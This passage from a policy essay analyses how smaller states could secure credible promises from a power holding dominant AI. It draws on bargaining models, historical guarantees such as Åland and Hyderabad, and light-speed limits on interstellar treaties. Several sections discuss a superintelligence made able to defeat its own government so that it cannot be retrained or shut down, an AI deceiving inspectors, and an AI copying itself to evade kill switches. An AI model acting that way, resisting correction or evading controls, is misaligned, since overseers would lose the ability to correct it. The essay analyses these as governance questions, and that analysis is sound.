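| Chance of winning later, *p′* | 0.05 | 0 |
| p − δp′ | 0.355 | 0.05 |
| (1 − δ)(1 + c) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value of fighting now | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Most it can expect from peace | 1.45 | 1 |

The middle power does better by fighting, even though it would probably lose. A permanent 40 per cent share of the benefits would be worth 4 to it, slightly more than war, and the rising power would also prefer that deal to war. But after a year the rising power could cut the share to 5 per cent and the middle power would have to accept, so the middle power has no reason to trust the deal.

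The tiny state does better by keeping the peace. Fighting is worth only 0.4 to it, so the rising power can satisfy it with less than half of one year's benefits and give it nothing afterwards. The tiny state can't credibly threaten to fight for more. Fearon notes that small states sometimes fight hopeless wars to show that they are hard to subdue. That reputation is useful against a power whose soldiers would die in a war, but a dominant AI system with an army of robots might lose little by fighting.

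These results depend on how much the middle power would lose in a war and how fast it is declining. If it would lose more than about two and a half years of the total benefits, it would do better to keep the peace, and it could lose far more than that in a nuclear war. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that several apparently different causes of war all involve large, rapid shifts in power. War becomes likely when the shift in one period is larger than what the two sides would save by keeping the peace. If both are very patient and war would destroy a fraction *d* of everything at stake, the shift has to exceed d/(1 − d). If war destroyed a fifth of the value, the shift would have to exceed 25 percentage points, and if it destroyed half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

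Suppose the middle power's chance of winning fell by 5 percentage points a year for seven years, instead of by 35 points at once. The rising power could compensate the middle power each year, starting by giving it most of the first year's benefits, and neither side would gain by fighting. But the middle power would still end up with a 5 per cent chance of winning and a correspondingly small share of the benefits. A slower intelligence explosion would make war less likely, but it wouldn't make the stronger side's promises any more reliable.

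This can happen even when neither side is malicious or misunderstands the other. Fearon stresses that a declining state fears a future attack less than the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker. Before the First World War, German and Austrian leaders worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but everyone would have known that it could push harder once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

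*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the argument to superintelligence. It estimates that a country developing superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries might therefore have a self-interested reason to attack first, even if they did not object to superintelligence itself. The essay argues that if the leader could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone, they would find that far more attractive than risking nuclear war.

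Sometimes a concession itself shifts power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, and Fearon suggests that one reason was its fear that Stalin would use the islands to demand more. A country that supplies chipmaking machines faces a similar choice. If it teaches the AI leader to build them, it may get a generous deal but have nothing left to withhold later.

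Fearon also describes a remedy, in which a rising state avoids a war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this by letting rivals make territorial gains to match their own. An AI leader could similarly share its chips and model weights. This would make its promises more credible because it would give up part of its lead, but it might refuse for the same reason.

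### Treaties that AI enforces

In Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill proposes a way for states to bind themselves without sharing power. Two countries would write a treaty, align all their military and police AI with it, including robots, and verify that the other had done the same. If a later president ordered an attack that the treaty forbade, the forces would refuse. Agreements between states usually lack an outside enforcer, but under this arrangement each state's own forces would hold it to the treaty.

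MacAskill thinks both sides would often want such treaties because they would avoid the waste of war and economic conflict. He adds that the treaties need not be permanent. Verifying them would depend on advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system. Inspectors would have to tell from a system's weights whether it would still obey the treaty in a crisis, which nobody can yet do reliably.

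The scheme is easier for equals than for unequal states, because inspectors must be able to find smaller violations when the balance of force is more one-sided. Suppose the United States and China each command a million robots, and one of them hides a thousand that don't obey the treaty. The other side's army could deal with those, but a thousand hidden robots might be enough to take over Luxembourg, so a treaty that protected Luxembourg would need a far more thorough search.

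The weaker state would also have worse tools for the search. It might have to rely on a much less capable system to judge whether a superintelligence was deceiving it, or borrow an inspection system from the country it was inspecting. Outside observers can count tanks and estimate the size of data centres from satellite images, but, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out, learning what algorithms are running inside is far harder. Jointly built inspection tools would help, particularly if the states developed them before one had a large lead.

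The same essay raises the hope that AI might produce reliable lie detectors, so that leaders could prove they meant to keep a treaty. This would help when states disagree about one another's intentions. It would not solve the commitment problem, because a leader can make a promise sincerely and later regret it, and a successor may never have made that promise.

### A superintelligence that refuses conquest

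Davidson's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* (2026) proposes a more one-sided arrangement. He assumes that American companies will develop superintelligence under US jurisdiction and that the United States might eventually produce 99 per cent of the world's output. He argues that countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should use their influence beforehand to demand a superintelligence that refuses to help crush them. At a minimum, it would never attack them or otherwise interfere with their sovereignty. A stronger version would also guarantee them continued access to frontier AI and other new technology.

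The case for the United States binding itself to treaties with weaker countries is that it would give up very little. It could still become as rich as it liked and protect its own security. Controlling Japan, for example, is not an important American goal, so the option may be worth less than Japan's cooperation. Even if middle powers fell far behind, their citizens could be very rich by today's standards and live without American interference.

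The difficulty is making the refusal last. If a future president wanted to invade Canada and the superintelligence refused to help, the president could order engineers to retrain it, switch it off, or build a more powerful system without the rule. Congress could repeal any law that required the rule. As a last resort, the army could destroy the data centres running the system. The promise is fully binding only if all of these attempts would fail, which means the AI must be able to defeat the government that made the promise. Davidson calls this "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI".

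At that point the AI would be the dominant power, and Canada's safety would depend on the AI's values instead of Washington's. The AI's values might be more reliable, but if its training had gone wrong, neither country could correct them. One reader of Davidson's plan replies that aligning a superintelligence at all is the main obstacle to a good future, so it makes no sense to increase the risk of failure to give some nations a larger share.

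Verification would be correspondingly hard. Besides inspecting how the developers trained the system, inspectors would need to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it. They would have to consider which soldiers would obey the president, which factories could make new robots and who controlled the spare chips. Davidson compares the task to predicting "who would win this civil war". The prediction might be out of date within months.

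But it may be too much to require that a promise be impossible to break. Governments are physically able to violate their constitutions, yet many obey them. A president who first had to retrain the military's AI, dismiss the officials who objected and wait for a replacement would need time, and other countries could see some of this happening. If conquest offers the United States as little as Davidson supposes, a moderate obstacle might be enough to prevent it in most years. Over longer periods, though, even a small yearly chance of a government willing to overcome the obstacle adds up.

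Davidson expects any real hand-over to be gradual, with no clear point after which people could no longer take back control. He also suggests a limited version, in which the superintelligence would refuse for only two years to help crush middle powers. That might protect them through a software-driven intelligence explosion, after which the countries that make chips would have more influence.

Suppose that, in the earlier model, the rising power gives the middle power all the benefits this year and guarantees them for two more, after which the middle power's share falls to 5 per cent. Peace is then worth about 3.1 to the middle power, still less than the 3.9 it expects from war. A two-year guarantee therefore works only if the middle power's position recovers by the time the guarantee ends. That position might not recover if the superintelligence had spent those two years finding ways to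 make chips without foreign suppliers.

The promise would also need a definition of interference. Few would dispute that an invasion counts. But American investors might buy most of a country's farmland, or an American company might threaten to withdraw the AI that runs its hospitals unless parliament changed a law. An AI that refused only to help with conquest would permit both. The country would keep its borders and elections but lose much of its ability to refuse what the dominant power offered. A broader rule would protect it better, but would require the AI to judge every commercial dispute between a giant economy and a small one.

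### The rules AI developers have published

AI companies already publish rules that work somewhat like a weak version of this proposal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude is supposed to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, highlights the constitution's comparison of Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters.

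To judge legitimacy, Claude is meant to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or other checks still apply, and whether they are acting openly. These criteria fit a coup better than they fit the conquest of another country. An elected government might openly declare war with the approval of its legislature and courts, and so meet much of the test at home while violating its neighbour's sovereignty. A treaty could state more exactly what the AI must refuse.

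The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Claude may decline to take part in something, but it should not resist being replaced. This is a sensible precaution while developers can't be sure that training has produced the values they intended. But it means the refusal doesn't bind anyone who controls the training, because people who can retrain an AI to fix bad values can also retrain it to drop a good rule. A developer could make the refusal fully binding only by giving up the precaution.

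Anthropic can change the document too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make amendments difficult, but notes that the text doesn't specify who must approve them. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects to the word "constitution". A political constitution protects the governed by limiting their ruler's power, and the article argues that Anthropic's document does not attempt this. The document also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

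The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains "red-line principles" under which humanity should stay in control of how people use AI, and OpenAI will not allow its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would settle moral questions for everyone. Some of its commitments limit what OpenAI itself does. For example, it promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use hidden instructions to make a model intentionally less objective. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a later statement of principles by its chief executive, Sam Altman, opposes the concentration of power in a few companies.

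OpenAI's worry about imposing its own morality would be less serious if the rule came from a treaty, because the model would then enforce terms that states had agreed on instead of its developer's opinions. States have not agreed to either company's rules. These are promises by the developer, and a government may not accept them.

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government in late 2025 and early 2026, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, shows how a state might respond when a developer refuses some uses of its AI. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal, 2026) describes how the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, even while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. A developer's refusal can therefore delay a state and hurt it politically. But a state with several suppliers can turn to another one, so a middle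 power relying on such refusals would need every capable supplier to have the same rule.

### What middle powers can bargain with

If middle powers cannot get a binding promise from the leader, they could try to ensure that it continues to need them. This is the first stage of Davidson's plan, and he thinks it might be enough on its own. The United States needs allies to stay ahead of China, and he is unsure which country would develop superintelligence first or win the industrial race that followed. Under his plan, middle powers would help the United States and in return demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American firms, and comparable access for their armed forces.

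Access to frontier AI might be enough to keep weaker countries economically important, because AI creates value in combination with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies competed to supply a German manufacturer, much of the profit could stay in Germany. The same process makes it hard for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. A monopoly on frontier AI, or export controls, could prevent other countries from sharing in the gains.

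The United States has already used controls of that kind. Anton Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave a limited group early access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. The initial list included no firms or governments outside the United States, and the US government intervened when the company wanted to expand it. An executive order later gave the government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. In a dispute with Anthropic, the Trump administration also used export controls that effectively cut off global access to Claude Fable 5, then the industry's leading model.

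Leicht argues that 193 countries without a frontier developer risk becoming a "permanent periphery". Their people might live well by today's standards but have almost no influence over the countries that use AI best. A delay of a few months in getting the best models matters most where one AI system competes directly with another, as in cyberattack and defence or financial trading. In these fields, whether a country's model is good enough depends on its opponent's model. Leicht writes in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* that the safety of countries without a frontier developer from AI-powered threats depends on access to the best foreign defences.

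Leicht thinks that building domestic AI and protecting it from foreign competition would push middle powers into the periphery. A country that required its firms to use inferior AI would make their products more expensive, so it would soon have to protect those firms as well, and then their customers. Taiwan and South Korea sheltered young industries and then returned to world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the countries they had to catch up with. A middle power isolated during an AI boom would probably be growing more slowly. Davidson also advises against trying to match American frontier models.

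Leicht recommends that middle powers host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed use of the models that run there. The developers are short of sites, electricity and political support for data centres, and a middle power could provide all three. The United States would find it hard to break the deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. This guarantee is valuable while computing power is scarce, but a superintelligence that could build data centres cheaply in the United States might make it worth very little.

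Countries can also keep control of bottlenecks, which are goods that AI developers or users can't easily do without. The Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea produces high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan makes the chips themselves. The robots and medicines that AI designs also have to be manufactured, which could favour Germany, Italy, Japan and India. Leicht and Ball (2026) add in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

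Bottlenecks and adoption affect bargaining in different ways. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, it would hurt the AI leader. If the Netherlands ran its tax office and hospitals on American AI, losing access would hurt the Netherlands most, although the supplier would also lose a customer. Davidson counts adoption as a source of influence because AI companies would lose revenue if they cut off large customers. That loss might deter a company that needs the money, but it is less likely to restrain a government pursuing dominance. Segal warns that AI companies themselves could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or the regulation of online content.

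A credible alternative supplier would reduce this dependence. Davidson proposes that middle powers be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of to the United States if Washington denies them access. He admits this is far outside what is politically acceptable today. The threat works only while China remains a serious competitor and offers better terms, and China would have the same commitment problem if it won.

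Davidson also describes ways to punish a broken promise. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could keep forces able to survive a first strike and retaliate. Others might demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could destroy the hardware if the United States withdrew access after developing superintelligence. A reliable switch would address the commitment problem, since the stronger side would lose the source of its strength if it broke the deal. But the superintelligence would have ample opportunity to copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch, and a hacker or a false alarm might trigger it during a crisis. The United States would also have to accept the switch when it was already strong enough to refuse.

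All these sources of leverage weaken as the leader pulls ahead, so Davidson urges middle powers to press for guarantees continuously. They could begin with modest demands, such as the right to see the rules governing AI systems that the US government uses, and a requirement that powerful military AI obey international law. Leicht is also cautious about how long any economic advantage would last. He thinks a good position gives a country resources and time to find the next one, but requires it to accept deep technological dependence.

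Bargaining power is also very unevenly distributed among weaker states. Bhutan makes no lithography machines and has no nuclear weapons, so it would depend on guarantees that larger states had negotiated, and allies don't always honour their commitments. The wording of those guarantees would matter greatly to Bhutan. A superintelligence that refused to attack any recognised state would protect Bhutan as well as Japan, and the United States would give up little more by agreeing to it. But the countries with bargaining power might settle for a rule that protected only themselves.

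## How small polities have fared beside stronger powers

Small polities have lived beside much stronger ones for as long as there have been states, often with a written promise of protection. Political scientists have counted how often states disappear and how often they keep their alliance commitments in war. The overall alliance figures combine promises not to attack a partner with promises to help one, so they don't show how often a strong power keeps a promise to leave a weak one alone. That is the promise that would matter most under a dominant AI system, and the best evidence on how often it is kept comes from individual cases.

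### Whether allies keep their promises in war

Studies from the 1980s suggested that a state's allies joined it in war only about a quarter of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) argued that this figure ignored what the treaties said. Some treaties promise only neutrality or consultation, and many apply only to a particular enemy or region. For example, the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization obliged the United States to act only against communist aggression, so it didn't require the US to defend Pakistan, another member, against India in 1971 (Storm, 2023, *Measuring alliance reliability*), though a separate agreement with Pakistan did. Leeds and colleagues compared each state's conduct with the terms of its treaty and found that allies kept their commitments 74.5 per cent of the time between 1816 and 1944.

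*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) finds that states broke their alliance commitments more often if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break a treaty, and Leeds argues that they face milder consequences for doing so. This is discouraging for anyone relying on a dominant AI system's early promises, because the system would have become far stronger since making them. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* disputes the finding about democracies, reporting that reliability depends on geopolitical circumstances and opportunities to back out, not on domestic institutions.

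*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003, and the overall share of promises kept fell to 50 per cent. *Uncle Sucker* (Logan, 2023) puts the share at 66 per cent before the Second World War and 22 per cent after it. Defence pacts, which promise help to a partner under attack, were kept even less often. Going by Storm's figures, allies kept 36 of 59 such promises before 1945 and 6 of 43 afterwards.

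The newest estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war over two centuries. The paper also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for the low figure for those alliances. It counts alliances and individual allies separately, and the two counts can differ greatly. If an enemy attacks one member of a ten-member alliance and eight of the others stay out of the war, counting by ally gives eight broken promises, while counting by alliance gives at most one.

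The figures also depend on what counts as help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count an ally as having helped only if it fought, meaning that it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle. In 1958 China shelled islands held by Taiwan, and American warships escorted supply convoys towards them until the crisis eased. The data record this as a broken promise because the United States didn't join the fighting. But most American treaties of this kind only require each party to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". When Honduras and El Salvador went to war with each other in 1969, the United States had promised to defend both.

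Storm's most important criticism concerns the alliances that never enter the data. An alliance that frightens off every attacker is a complete success, but these studies count only alliances that face a war. Suppose there are 80 firm alliances, whose members would help one another 95 per cent of the time, and 20 shaky ones, whose members would do so 30 per cent of the time. Average reliability is then 82 per cent. But attackers prefer victims with unreliable friends. If they test 2 of the firm alliances and 8 of the shaky ones, allies will on average help in

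(2 × 0.95) + (8 × 0.3) = 4.3

cases out of 10, and a researcher will record a reliability of 43 per cent. The problem is worse for recent decades. War tested 53 per cent of defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19 per cent of those active between 1945 and 2003, and NATO is not among them.

Alliances are therefore probably more reliable than the lower estimates suggest. But they deter only attackers who fear a war with the victim's allies, and a dominant AI system would have no reason to fear one. An alliance of weaker polities against it would be one of the unreliable ones.

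### How states die

In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945 a state died every three years on average, although the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. At the same rate per state, today's world would lose about one a year. Roughly a quarter of all states in that period died by force at some point. According to Fazal's *State Death*, about half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist.

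States caught between two rivals were in the greatest danger. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, attributes this to a commitment problem. Each rival fears that the other will seize the state between them and grow stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves for this reason. Andorra, between France and Spain, is an exception. A Spanish bishop and the ruler of France are its joint heads of state, so neither country could take it without also taking the other's share.

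A state's own power was a poor predictor of whether it survived. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, reaches the same conclusion from a larger set of cases, including unrecognized self-governing territories such as Somaliland. His chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) also strongly supports the finding about buffer states. In a review, Gleditsch calls Lemke's definition of state death unconventional because it includes cases in which the rulers of an unrecognized territory take over the national government.

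Violent state death almost ceased after 1945. Fazal attributes much of this decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and then enforced. She also points to nuclear weapons, and to trade, which let countries buy resources they might once have seized.

Others doubt that the norm did so much. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, while attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies recognised. Governments now tend to seize small, thinly populated places without a garrison and then try to avoid a war. Altman concludes that they are avoiding aggression likely to start a war, and that respect for borders explains little of this behaviour. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, also thinks a norm about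 territory is an inadequate explanation. Lemke (2025), in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, finds no fall in the death rate of recognised states after 1945 when he looks only at the developing world.

This disagreement matters for polities facing a dominant power because, if fear of war has protected small states, that protection would disappear once one power could win without a serious fight. A norm against conquest might last longer, because a dominant system could be built to follow it. But Fazal warns that the present norm depends on American power and preferences, and RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) argues that it is already crumbling. Russia tried to take an entire country when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and other powers may be tempted to try the same if Russia keeps some of the land.

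### Two guarantees that held: Åland and Monaco

Åland is a group of Baltic islands with about 30,000 people, most of whom speak Swedish. It belongs to Finland, which has almost 200 times as many people. When Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders petitioned to join Sweden. The League of Nations gave the islands to Finland in 1921, on condition that Finland protect the islanders' language and local ownership of land, and let them govern themselves. If Finland broke these conditions, Åland's parliament could complain to the League. Ten states also agreed to keep the islands neutral and unfortified, so outside powers had less to gain by seizing them.

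The League dissolved in 1946 and no other body took over as guarantor, yet Åland's autonomy has grown since then. Swedish is still its only official language. Newcomers normally need Finnish citizenship, five years' residence and adequate Swedish before they can vote in its parliamentary elections or buy land freely. Åland's parliament makes the law on schools, health care and policing, while Finland controls foreign policy and most criminal law. Finland can't change this division alone, because any amendment needs a two-thirds majority in Åland's parliament as well as a special majority in Finland's.

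Finnish courts and politicians obey that rule, and Sweden would notice if they stopped. But the islanders originally asked to leave Finland, and they never got to.

Monaco has about 39,000 people on two square kilometres of the French coast. In a 1918 treaty, France promised to defend Monaco's independence and territory, and Monaco agreed to use its sovereignty in line with French political, military and economic interests. Italian troops occupied Monaco in 1942, and France, which had lost to Germany two years earlier, could not stop them.

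In 1962 France set up customs checks around Monaco to put pressure on it, because French people and companies were moving there to avoid tax. Monaco gave way the next year and let France tax many of the French citizens who lived there. Monaco still has its own prince, parliament, laws and courts, and it joined the United Nations in 1993. Daily life is in French, while the traditional language, Monégasque, survives largely because schools teach it.

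No court forced France to keep its promise to Monaco. But annexation would have gained France little that it couldn't get through pressure, and would have embarrassed it in front of its allies. Monaco can decide most things for itself, but it could not refuse France's demands in 1962.

### Two guarantees that failed: the Cherokee Nation and Hyderabad

The United States ratified some 370 treaties with Native nations. One of them, signed in 1791, guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not given up. The United States had good reason to be careful then, because war would have been expensive and Britain and Spain were close enough to arm its enemies. By 1820 Britain had stopped supporting Native nations and Spain had agreed to hand over Florida. Meanwhile cotton had made Cherokee land more valuable, and prospectors found gold there a few years later.

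By the time Georgia declared that its laws applied on Cherokee land, the Cherokee had adopted a written constitution and started a newspaper printed partly in their own script. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that those laws did not apply there, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. His government then signed a removal treaty with a small faction that the Cherokee government disowned. In 1838 soldiers drove about 16,000 people west, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

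The removal treaty promised that the Cherokee's new land would never become part of a state without their consent. Congress abolished their courts in 1898. The Supreme Court later ruled that Congress could break its treaties with Native nations without their consent, and in 1907 Congress made the Cherokee land part of the state of Oklahoma.

The Cherokee Nation elected its own chief again in 1971 and now has more than 450,000 citizens, but only about 2,000 people, most of them elderly, speak Cherokee as a first language. The old treaties still had some legal force. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never abolished the reservation of the neighbouring Muscogee Nation, and an Oklahoma court applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee reservation in 2021.

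British India contained more than 500 princely states, whose rulers managed internal affairs under British supervision. Britain had signed treaties with many Indian states, and Fazal notes that their leaders often took these treaties as recognition of statehood. Britain annexed several of these states anyway, including Punjab and Nagpur. After the rebellion of 1857, Queen Victoria promised to honour the remaining treaties and take no more territory.

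Hyderabad, India's most populous princely state, had about 16 million people, its own currency and a university that taught in Urdu. When its ruler, the Nizam, tried to recover a province from British control, the viceroy told him in 1926 that no Indian ruler could claim to negotiate with Britain as an equal. Britain was a party to the treaties with the princely states and also made the final decision on what they meant.

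Britain kept the Nizam of Hyderabad on his throne until it left India in 1947, and then declared its treaties with the princes over. India, which surrounded Hyderabad, had never signed them. The Nizam tried to stay independent while a militia that supported him terrorised his opponents. He appealed to the UN Security Council, which took no action, and in September 1948 the Indian army conquered the state in five days. A team that the Indian government sent to Hyderabad estimated that 27,000 to 40,000 people died during and after the invasion, although Open's *Forged In Fire* describes the state's integration as peaceful.

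English soon replaced Urdu at the university, and in 1956 India divided Hyderabad along linguistic lines. Most of its people spoke Telugu, Marathi or Kannada and had never had much say in how the Nizam governed, but under India they could vote. Britain's treaties had protected the Nizam, so most of his subjects lost no self-government when the treaties failed.

India then made its own promise to the princes by guaranteeing them annual payments in its constitution. When the government tried to end their privileges in 1970, the Supreme Court sided with the princes. Parliament amended the constitution the next year and stopped the payments.

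Similar treaties ended very differently in the Gulf. Counterfire's *Shattered Lands* describes Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as remnants of the same princely system. When Britain eventually withdrew, no single successor state surrounded them as India surrounded Hyderabad, and all three became independent.

### Which protections could survive a dominant system

The table compares the four cases. We can't tell from them how much each condition contributes, because there are so few cases and several conditions often occur together.

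| | Rival powers | Outside guarantor | Value to the stronger side | Court or rule the stronger side obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Åland | Several around the Baltic | The League until 1946 | Mostly military, reduced by neutrality | Yes |
| Monaco | Italy, at times | None that could act | Low | Little role |
| Cherokee Nation | Britain and Spain, until about 1820 | None | High | Not in 1832 |
| Hyderabad | None near enough to help | The UN, which did not act | High | None |

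A dominant AI system would have no rivals, so buffer states would gain because nobody would need to seize them before somebody else did. But a weak polity could no longer turn to a rival power for help. *The Status Quo Coalition* (2023), an essay on a history blog, argues that weaker states oppose a leading power as long as they have a chance of containing it. Once they have none, they quickly switch to supporting it, hoping to survive as clients with some autonomy. If the leading power later weakens, they turn against it just as quickly, which is why empires with many vassals can decline slowly and then collapse suddenly, as Assyria did in the late 7th century BC. A dominant system that foresaw this might allow its clients less autonomy from the start.

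Outside guarantors would also lose their power, since they could protest but not force compliance. Åland's experience suggests that a guarantor may matter most at the beginning. Finland kept its promise after the League dissolved, when the arrangement was 25 years old and part of ordinary politics. Polities negotiating with a future dominant system might therefore benefit from guarantors who were strong only in the early years. However, Finland still had neighbours whose opinion it cared about.

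The protection that comes from having land of little value to a stronger power is easier to reproduce under a dominant AI system. A system with the resources of space would probably want Monaco's land even less than France does. But Monaco was safe because annexing it would have brought little benefit and some trouble. If annexation became almost no trouble, a trivial reason might be enough to prompt it. A territory's value can also rise suddenly, as it did when prospectors found gold on Cherokee land.

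Courts are probably the most promising protection, because a dominant system could improve on the historical ones. The Supreme Court's 1832 ruling failed because the people who commanded soldiers chose not to enforce it. If a system's own forces obeyed its courts directly, no president could block enforcement. But courts normally apply existing law, and Congress and India's parliament both got out of promises by changing the law. Åland has better protection because Finland needs its consent to change the terms of its autonomy. A dominant system could adopt the same rule for every polity, though the rule would bind only as long as nobody could retrain the system to ignore it.

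Some polities have also recovered their independence after every protection failed. Fazal finds that about half the states that lost their independence by force since 1816 later regained it, and that nationalist resistance made this more likely. Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization* lists Fiji, Korea and Cambodia among the states that returned, usually when colonial rule ended. Korea regained its independence only after Japan lost a world war. The Cherokee regained much of their self-government because American law and opinion changed. No one could defeat a dominant AI system in a war, so polities under it could recover their independence only if its policy toward them changed, and lock-in would rule that out too.

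## Treaties and alliances between planets and star systems

Distance protected many small polities until ships and railways made them easy to reach. Space might restore that protection, since nothing travels faster than light. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who sees space as offering "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics". Polities that escaped might still want treaties with one another to trade, keep the peace or forbid the worst cruelties. The reliability of those treaties would depend heavily on the distance between the polities.

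Light from Earth takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars and about four hours to reach Neptune. It takes 4.2 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the sun, and about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Governments have coped with communication delays before. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* gives the example of ancient Israelite communities, which depended on runners to carry laws and warnings. Forethought cites the writer Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century.

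By that standard, one government could rule all the planets of one sun, but Proxima Centauri is 17 times too far away. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back to the solar system*, an essay on the EA Forum, concludes that a government here could rule colonies around the closest handful of stars at most. It could choose settlers who shared its values, but nobody knows how long their descendants would keep them. The distance limit applies to a government that sends orders from a capital, whereas an AI could travel with the settlers and govern them locally.

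### How long a treaty can wait for an answer

Independent worlds could still keep a treaty if each expected to lose by cheating. Suppose each world receives a benefit of *R* a year while both comply. A world that cheats receives a larger benefit, *T*, each year until the other side's response takes effect *L* years later. The treaty then collapses for good, and the cheater receives *P* a year, which is less than *R*. Both worlds value a benefit next year at *δ* times the same benefit today.

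Keeping the treaty is worth R/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth

[T(1 − δᴸ) + Pδᴸ] / (1 − δ).

A world therefore does at least as well by keeping the treaty if

δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the right-hand side is one half. With a discount of 0.1 per cent a year, *δ* is 0.999, and cooperation fails once the delay exceeds about 690 years. News of the cheating has to reach the victim, and the response may take as long to travel back, so such a treaty could work between worlds up to about 345 light years apart.

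| Treaty partner | Signal there and back | δᴸ | Does the treaty hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 6 to 44 minutes | 1.00 | Yes |
| Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 0.99 | Yes |
| A star 500 light years away | 1,000 years | 0.37 | No |
| Andromeda | 5 million years | 0.00 | No |

Light-speed delays would hardly affect treaties between planets. If Martian inspectors needed two years to find a hidden weapons factory, the extra minutes their report took to reach another planet would make no difference. These treaties would mostly succeed or fail for the same reasons as treaties on Earth.

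The 690-year limit depends heavily on the assumed payoffs and discount rate. If cheating yielded only 3.1 a year instead of 5, the treaty could survive a delay of about 3,000 years. More patient partners could also tolerate longer delays, but a treaty with Andromeda would require a yearly discount rate below about 1 in 7 million. That rate has to include the chance that the other side collapses or changes its mind. Treaties over the longest distances would therefore favour polities that had locked in their values. These might be predictable enough, whereas a polity still free to revise its values could hardly promise anything for five million years.

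Patience does not help a world dealing with a dominant power. If the stronger side would do at least as well after the treaty collapsed (*P*) as while it held (*R*), the fraction is 1 or more, and even a delay of a few minutes is too long.

### Whether territory in space would be easy to defend

A weak polity might not need a treaty if conquering it took more resources than anyone could spare. Several researchers expect defence dominance between stars, meaning that holding territory would take far fewer resources than conquering it.

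Their main reason is that an invader has to stop. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that the attacker's own industry can accelerate a ship at the start of its journey, but nobody will help it to slow down at the other end. The ship must therefore carry fuel for braking, and the attacker must accelerate that fuel too. For a ship travelling at speed *v*, with an engine whose exhaust leaves at speed *u*, the mass at launch for each tonne that arrives is

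[(1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c)]^(c/2u),

where *c* is the speed of light. Suppose the exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, which is far beyond any engine today. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light then needs 243 tonnes at launch for each tonne that arrives, and at nine-tenths of the speed of light it needs about 2.5 million. If a tonne of defences could stop a tonne of invaders, a small polity could hold off a neighbour with a hundred times its resources.

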